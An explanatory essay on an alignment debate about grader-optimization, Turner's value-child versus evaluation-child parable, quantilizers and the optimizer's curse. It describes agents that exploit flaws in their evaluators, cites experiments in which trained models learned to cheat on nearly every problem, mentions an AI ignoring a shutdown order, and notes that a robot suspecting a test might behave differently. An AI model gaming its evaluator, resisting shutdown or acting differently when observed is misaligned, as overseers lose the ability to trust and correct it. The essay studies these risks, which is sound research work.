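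In a related exchange, one commenter expected practical planners to use *softmax*, which chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(score/β), and thought this would undermine the usual arguments about argmax. The researcher Wei Dai replied that the two behave alike when the scores are far apart. If an AI with a flawed goal expects to score vastly higher by ignoring an order to shut down, it will almost always ignore the order under softmax too.

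### The cost in capability

Every limit on the search also excludes some good plans. Suppose again that true values and errors under the base distribution are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that one plan in 10^12 is adversarial. Leaving the adversarial plans out of the average, a quantilizer achieves the following:

| q | Average true value of the chosen plan | Highest possible chance of an adversarial plan |
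|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 10^12 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 in 10^11 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 1 in 10^9 |
| 10^−6 | 3.5 | 1 in a million |
| 10^−12 | 5.1 | No guarantee |

Lowering q from 0.001 to 10^−6 raises the average value by about 1.1 but raises the limit on the risk a thousandfold. A designer who fears adversarial plans can therefore get most of the benefit while the limit on the risk is still low. But a planner that took the best of 10^100 plans would reach about 15 if there were no adversarial plans, so a rival who ignores the risk may see a large advantage in searching further.

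Dai objected to Turner and Baker's position, arguing that an AI that does not use argmax, or approximate it as well as it can, will lose a fair fight against another developer's AI that does, such as economic competition from equal starting positions. He wanted a solution to alignment that would not require giving up argmax. Another commenter similarly thought that refusing to build planners that search for high-scoring plans would help only if such planners proved ineffective or people could be persuaded not to build them.

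Turner replied that Dai had it backwards. An argmax planner has to spend effort protecting its evaluator against the same plans it works to find. A sensible agent would avoid large parts of the plan space and use its resources elsewhere. Dai answered that such an agent still searches the rest of the space. To be as competent as a human society, it might have to search as much as one does, and might find as many harmful ideas.

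Turner's reply is convincing for plans that mislead the planner about their results. In the maths example, a rival who draws 10,000 answers loses to one who stops at 24. The reply is less convincing for plans that really achieve the rival's aim but harm others. MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. The crash would be a disaster for everyone else, which the score leaves out, but the rival would still make a real profit.

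## Giving the agent the goal instead of the evaluation

Quantilizers and similar methods keep a flawed score and limit how strongly the planner selects for it. Turner instead proposes that the score should not be the agent's aim. In a later essay, he argues that an agent that wants flowers, rather than a high flower rating, doesn't need an evaluator that is right about every plan.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

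Turner explains the difference with a parable. A mother wants her son, who has been getting into trouble at school, to take his education seriously. Suppose she could give him either of two motives. *Evaluation-child* cares only about doing what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and he uses his mental model of her to rate his plans. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well.

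At first the two children act alike. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. So he works a little less and spends more time there. Later he studies how the model produces its ratings. He finds that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, and from then on his plans have nothing to do with schoolwork.

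Value-child has no reason to look for such plans. In Turner's example, the child's friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that he would daydream about it during maths and learn less, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He compares possible actions and chooses one, but he doesn't search for the plan that he would rate highest.

Turner assumes in the parable that the mother can install either motive. Wei Dai asked how anyone would produce value-child. Turner replied that he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but that people who care about working hard exist, so it must be possible. He suggested sweets and praise at the right moments, with an explanation of what they were for. For an AI that makes diamonds, he proposed taking a pretrained model and rewarding it whenever it collects a diamond. Another commenter pointed out that two children could draw different lessons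 from the same upbringing. This difficulty doesn't arise in the parable because value-child is assumed to have exactly the value his mother had in mind.

### Values that can be inexact

Turner calls a value a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person who values candy might reach for it when they see it, plan to get some when they are hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. They would still value candy if they didn't salivate. Errors in an evaluator matter far more under a complete search, because a single bad plan with the highest score is enough to ruin the result.

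Turner also compares two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white ones. He expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. He doesn't expect this of an AI that wants high diamond ratings, even if the ratings are a smart person's best guesses at how many diamonds a plan would produce.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that an evaluator can be forgiving too. If it compares a plan with a billion graded patterns and averages the results, it will work about as well without a few of them. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, objected that the danger lies in wrong values rather than incomplete ones. A designer might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because she mistook them for real ones. Or she might reward real diamonds while the agent was thinking of pretty, transparent rocks, and the agent might later fill the universe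 with quartz. Shah also imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

Turner's candy example shows that an agent can still have a value after losing part of it. The example doesn't cover Shah's cases, in which the agent's value is intact but is for the wrong thing.

### The non-adversarial principle

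According to the *non-adversarial principle*, a rule from earlier work on alignment, designers should not build a computation that is trying to hurt them, even if they expect to contain it. The usual comparison is with a toaster, since nobody builds one with a heating element and then adds a small refrigerator to cool the toast.

Turner argues that grader-optimization breaks this rule. The planner looks for plans that fool the evaluator, while the designer tries to build an evaluator that resists them. Even if the evaluator succeeds, the two have wasted computing power working against each other. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter.

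Charles Foster, who had commented on drafts of the essays, at first went further and suggested that such an agent would reject its own design on reflection, because the design works against its interests. Shah answered that an agent whose only aim is a high score has no reason to regard a fooled evaluator as a mistake. AIXI, for instance, would not achieve its aim better by giving up its reward. Foster agreed that he had claimed too much.

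The conflict is therefore between the agent and its designer, and Shah argued that the same conflict arises when the agent has a goal of its own. The designer tries to make the goal match what she wants, while the agent looks for plans that do well by the goal as it stands, including plans she would hate. This is true, but an agent with a slightly wrong goal gains nothing from the mismatch itself, whereas Evaluation-child has a reason to look for errors in the ratings because he gains from every one.

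### Choosing how to search

An agent that wants flowers also has a reason to avoid fooling itself. Turner's argument has four steps:

1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. It can apply the same standard to ways of thinking. For example, it can ask whether it should search through plans that involve simulating a hostile superintelligence, which might trick it into believing that the plan makes diamonds.
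3. It predicts that such a search would produce few diamonds.
4. It therefore spends its time on better methods of making diamonds.

Turner calls an agent that can think about its own thinking in this way *reflective*. Foster illustrated what a brute-force planner lacks by writing out the error report its program would produce if interrupted. The program lists all plans and applies the evaluator to each one, including adversarial plans. It never predicts what would happen if it generated plans by a particular method. Foster argued that if it did, it would conclude that a complete search ends with a plan that fools the evaluator, and it would reject that method.

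Vivek Hebbar, another participant, gave a more formal version. Suppose an agent ultimately cares about an ideal utility function U, and its evaluator, Eval, estimates U imperfectly. The agent uses Eval to score the plan "search widely and carry out whatever Eval rates highest". Eval can predict that the search will probably find a plan that Eval rates highly but that scores poorly under U, so it gives the proposal a low score. Turner liked the argument but doubted that people have anything like U, because he thought a person's values consist entirely of shards.

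This part of Turner's answer is convincing but incomplete. The agent can reject a complete search if it knows that some plan would probably fool it, even if it doesn't know which one. It only has to compare a few search methods, which is much easier than scoring 10^100 plans correctly. But it also has to know roughly where its evaluator is unreliable. Before Stahlberg and Byrne ran their exact search, a translation system that could reflect on its methods would have had little reason to suspect that an empty translation might score highest.

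Turner accepts that value-child can still make serious mistakes. The commenter tailcalled imagined that the boy reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, asks a friend to operate, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen and was the kind of overestimate that concerned him. He claims only that value-child does not look for such plans on purpose. He added that one value can mislead another. For example, a person's desire for luxury might lead them to justify buying a golden laptop as good for the economy, which appeals to their altruism.

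### A sketch of a planning loop

Turner wrote a short program to show how such an agent might plan, and warned that it left a lot out. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty plan, which is to do nothing, and predict its consequences.
2. Have the diamond shard rate those consequences by how many diamonds they contain.
3. Sample five possible changes to the plan from a generative model, the part of the agent that comes up with ideas.
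4. Predict what would happen with each change, and keep the change if the rating goes up.
5. Carry out the plan, which may itself include a different kind of search.
6. If the task is unfinished, go back to step 3.

The published code mistakenly predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, so it would never accept a change. The comments show that it was meant to use the changed plan.

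A flower robot that worked this way might begin by predicting no flowers. Of its first five ideas, four do nothing useful and one is to pick the tulip by the gate, so it keeps that one and predicts one flower. After a few more rounds, it has a plan to pick five. By then it has considered perhaps 30 ideas, without looking at the rest of the plan space.

The program surprised Shah, who would have expected Turner to count it as a grader-optimizer. The loop keeps changing the plan to raise the shard's rating, and nothing in it tests for adversarial changes. If one of the five ideas is to add scraps of coloured paper, and the robot mistakes paper for flowers, the robot will accept the idea. Shah asked for a definition that excludes this program, includes agents that aim for human approval, and gives a reason to expect disaster only from those agents.

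Turner offered several definitions but said that none was sufficient. He said he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line between the two kinds of agent, so he relied on examples. A designer can't tell the two kinds apart by looking for an evaluator and a loop in the code, because both can have them.

### Errors the agent can recognise

The clearest difference between the two agents in this exchange is in how each uses its *world model*, the part that predicts consequences. Shah wrote each version as one line of code. One agent predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the other predicts what the diamond evaluator will output. Shah pointed out that both choose plans by the output of some predictive model. He thought the second agent might still work well if the evaluator gave low scores to plans that would trick or replace it.

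The two questions can be applied to the flower robot. Suppose its evaluator counts flowers and the robot considers four plans.

| Plan | Real flowers | Flowers the robot predicts | Score the robot predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick five tulips | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Collect ten scraps of paper, knowing that they are paper | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Collect ten scraps of paper, mistaking them for flowers | 0 | 10 | 10 |
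| Collect ten silk flowers, which the robot's concept of a flower includes | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A robot choosing between the tulips and paper that it recognises as paper will pick the tulips if it wants flowers and the paper if it wants a high score. Turner is right in this case, and greater intelligence makes the difference larger because a smarter robot recognises more of the evaluator's errors, which helps it avoid them if it wants flowers and exploit them if it wants the score.

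If the robots mistake the paper for flowers, both choose wrongly whatever their motives, but the one that wants flowers at least has a reason to get a better camera. The silk flowers are a worse problem for the designer because the robot has made no factual mistake, so learning more about silk won't change its choice.

Byrnes's main objection concerns this last kind of error. When a programmer tries to make an AI want diamonds, it ends up wanting diamonds as it understands them, which may not be how the programmer understands them. The AI can then find what it considers a clever way to make lots of diamonds and the programmer considers a loophole. This conflict seems to disappear only if one ignores the programmer, and Byrnes wrote that it is still there, "just off-stage".

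When someone else raised a similar objection, Turner asked whether a child who likes mocha is searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. He accepted that some differences would be disastrous, such as an AI wanting paperclips when people want love, but he considered this a different problem from the optimizer's curse. The distinction is fair, since an agent that prefers silk flowers isn't overrating anything by its own standard. But it doesn't help the designer, who still doesn't get the real flowers they wanted.

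Byrnes and Turner later discussed this, and Turner blamed the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing. On 26 December 2022 he added a note to the first essay to clarify that an agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimizer. In it he answered Byrnes's complaint that he was really opposed to simple, fixed evaluators, but did not address whether the agent's concept of a diamond will match the programmer's.

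### Matching failures

Shah challenged Turner's side to describe a failure of an agent aimed at evaluations that has no counterpart in an agent with goals of its own. He gave an example of a failure that does have a counterpart. An agent that wants a high diamond rating might alter its own brain so that it seems to have lots of diamonds. But designers who reward an agent whenever it sees diamonds might produce one that values the sight of diamonds, and that agent could alter its brain in the same way.

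Foster replied that to aim an agent at evaluations successfully, designers need an evaluator that the agent can't exploit, and they also have to make the agent care about that evaluator's output. If they give the agent the goal directly, they only have to make it care about diamonds.

Shah accepted this count but thought that both problems came from a deeper one, which is judging the agent's plans accurately. His argument was roughly this:

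- If designers cannot judge the agent's plans accurately during training, they will sometimes reward plans that come from the wrong values, and the agent will probably learn those values. Giving it the right goal therefore requires accurate judgement.
- If they can judge its plans accurately, they already have a good evaluator.
- So anyone able to give the agent the right goal could also build an evaluator that is safe to aim at.

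Shah himself called the argument loose. He said its main weakness is that giving an agent the right goal might require an 80% solution to the problem of judging plans, while giving it an evaluator to aim at might require a solution of 99% or more.

That weakness could be large. An evaluator used only in training has to judge just the plans the agent produces there, perhaps a million of them, whereas one that the agent tries to maximise has to withstand every plan the agent can find for as long as it operates. A few mistakes in training may do no harm, but they can also do a lot. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, only about 1.2% of the example solutions involved cheating, yet after reinforcement learning one of the models trained on them cheated on nearly every problem.

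Foster suggested that designers could examine the agent's reasons instead of its plans. If they could read its internal reasoning, they could reward reasoning aimed at diamonds, even when the resulting plan was too complicated to judge. Shah accepted this as a way of judging plans accurately. Reading the reasoning would also help with an agent aimed at evaluations, since designers could see when it expected a high rating only because it had found a way to fool the evaluator.

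By the end, Foster agreed that neither design was obviously better, but he still preferred giving the agent the goal. An agent aimed at evaluations would need an outside restraint for as long as it ran, and it would not be motivated to keep it in place. If he had to choose, Shah leaned toward giving the agent the evaluation. Designers often don't know exactly what they want, and an evaluator can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them find out. An agent with a fixed goal may have no reason to wait until they do.

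Turner and Shah never fully agreed. In Turner's summary, Turner thought it far harder to build a safe agent that aims at evaluations than one with a goal of its own, while Shah thought both were hard. Shah said he still did not understand the distinction clearly enough to tell which step of Turner's argument he disagreed with.

### Where the candidate plans come from

Turner said that he considers only a few plans at a time. Shah replied that considering few plans is not safe in itself, because some process has already narrowed the plan space to those few. If that process favours bad plans, the agent will choose among bad plans.

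Turner answered that an agent's motive also shapes the ideas that occur to it. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because they have spent years learning how to get different things. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for high ratings will tend to think of studying the evaluator, while one rewarded for diamonds will tend to think of ways to make diamonds. Shah didn't dispute this, but he pointed out that the comparison then depends on which plans earned rewards during training, and Turner's arguments for his design had said little about that.

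Dai worried that an AI that considered as many plans as a human society does would find as many harmful ideas as people do, or more if it explored unfamiliar ones. Turner replied that when people fall for scams and cults, other people have usually designed the ideas to win them over. Dai doubted this, since many strange religions and philosophies seem to come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions.

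The number of adversarial plans an agent encounters depends on how many plans it considers and what share of them are adversarial. The shares in this table are invented.

| Agent | Plans considered in a year | Share that is adversarial | Average number of adversarial plans met |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner that wants flowers | 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 100 million |
| A society of such planners | 3 × 10^14 | 1 in 10^12 | 300 |
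| The same society, avoiding all but one in 1,000 of these plans | 3 × 10^14 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.3 |
| One planner that looks for flaws in its evaluator | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The figure for a society assumes eight billion people who each consider 100 plans a day. Dai's worry is justified if the share stays constant as the search grows. Turner's answer requires reflective agents to reduce the share at least as fast as they expand their search. He gives a reason for them to try but doesn't estimate how well they would succeed.

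Dai gave charitable funders in the effective altruism movement as an example of people who manage the problem differently. They receive many proposals, some written to exploit their judgement. Nobody concludes that funding is hopeless, and the funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that funders should do this, because they live among other people, some of whom want status and power. But he argued that someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about winning grants.

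### Motive and breadth

The agent's motive and the breadth of its search both matter, and neither fully makes up for the other. A robot that wants flowers but compares all 10^100 plans by its own evaluator will carry out the one it overrates most. Turner expects that even an argmax over a person's own values would produce a garbage plan, such as twitching on the floor. A good motive helps because it gives a reflective agent a reason not to run such a search.

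Conversely, a narrow search gives little protection if the agent aims at its score. If one in 100 of its ideas exploits the evaluator, the agent has about a 5% chance of finding one among five ideas and a 99% chance among 500. Turner's case for changing the motive is therefore strongest for the limited planners that people could build, because breadth alone is enough to cause the failure in a complete search.

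Turner's argument also becomes weaker as the agent changes. He imagined a sceptic asking whether an AI in effect considers more options as it gets smarter, which would bring the curse back. He replied that an AI that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become smarter in a way that made it delude itself. Shah was less confident that good values are enough to prevent this. He expected several people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains, because they wouldn't be careful enough.

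Experiments can partly answer which of the two motives training produces, and the results so far are mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that an OpenAI model increasingly acted on its beliefs about its evaluator as capabilities training went on. But most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone never learned to cheat, although cheating would have earned the same reward. So rewarding a robot for flowers doesn't guarantee that it will want either the flowers or the reward.

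To find out which of two motives an agent has learned, a designer has to test it where they lead to different choices. Foster's example was CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs towards a coin. If the coin is always in the right-hand corner during training, an agent that wants the coin behaves like one that wants the corner until somebody moves the coin. With the flower robot, the designer could offer scraps of paper that the robot can recognise as paper but its evaluator is known to count as flowers. If the robot leaves them alone, that is some evidence that it wants flowers, though a robot that suspected a test might leave them alone too.
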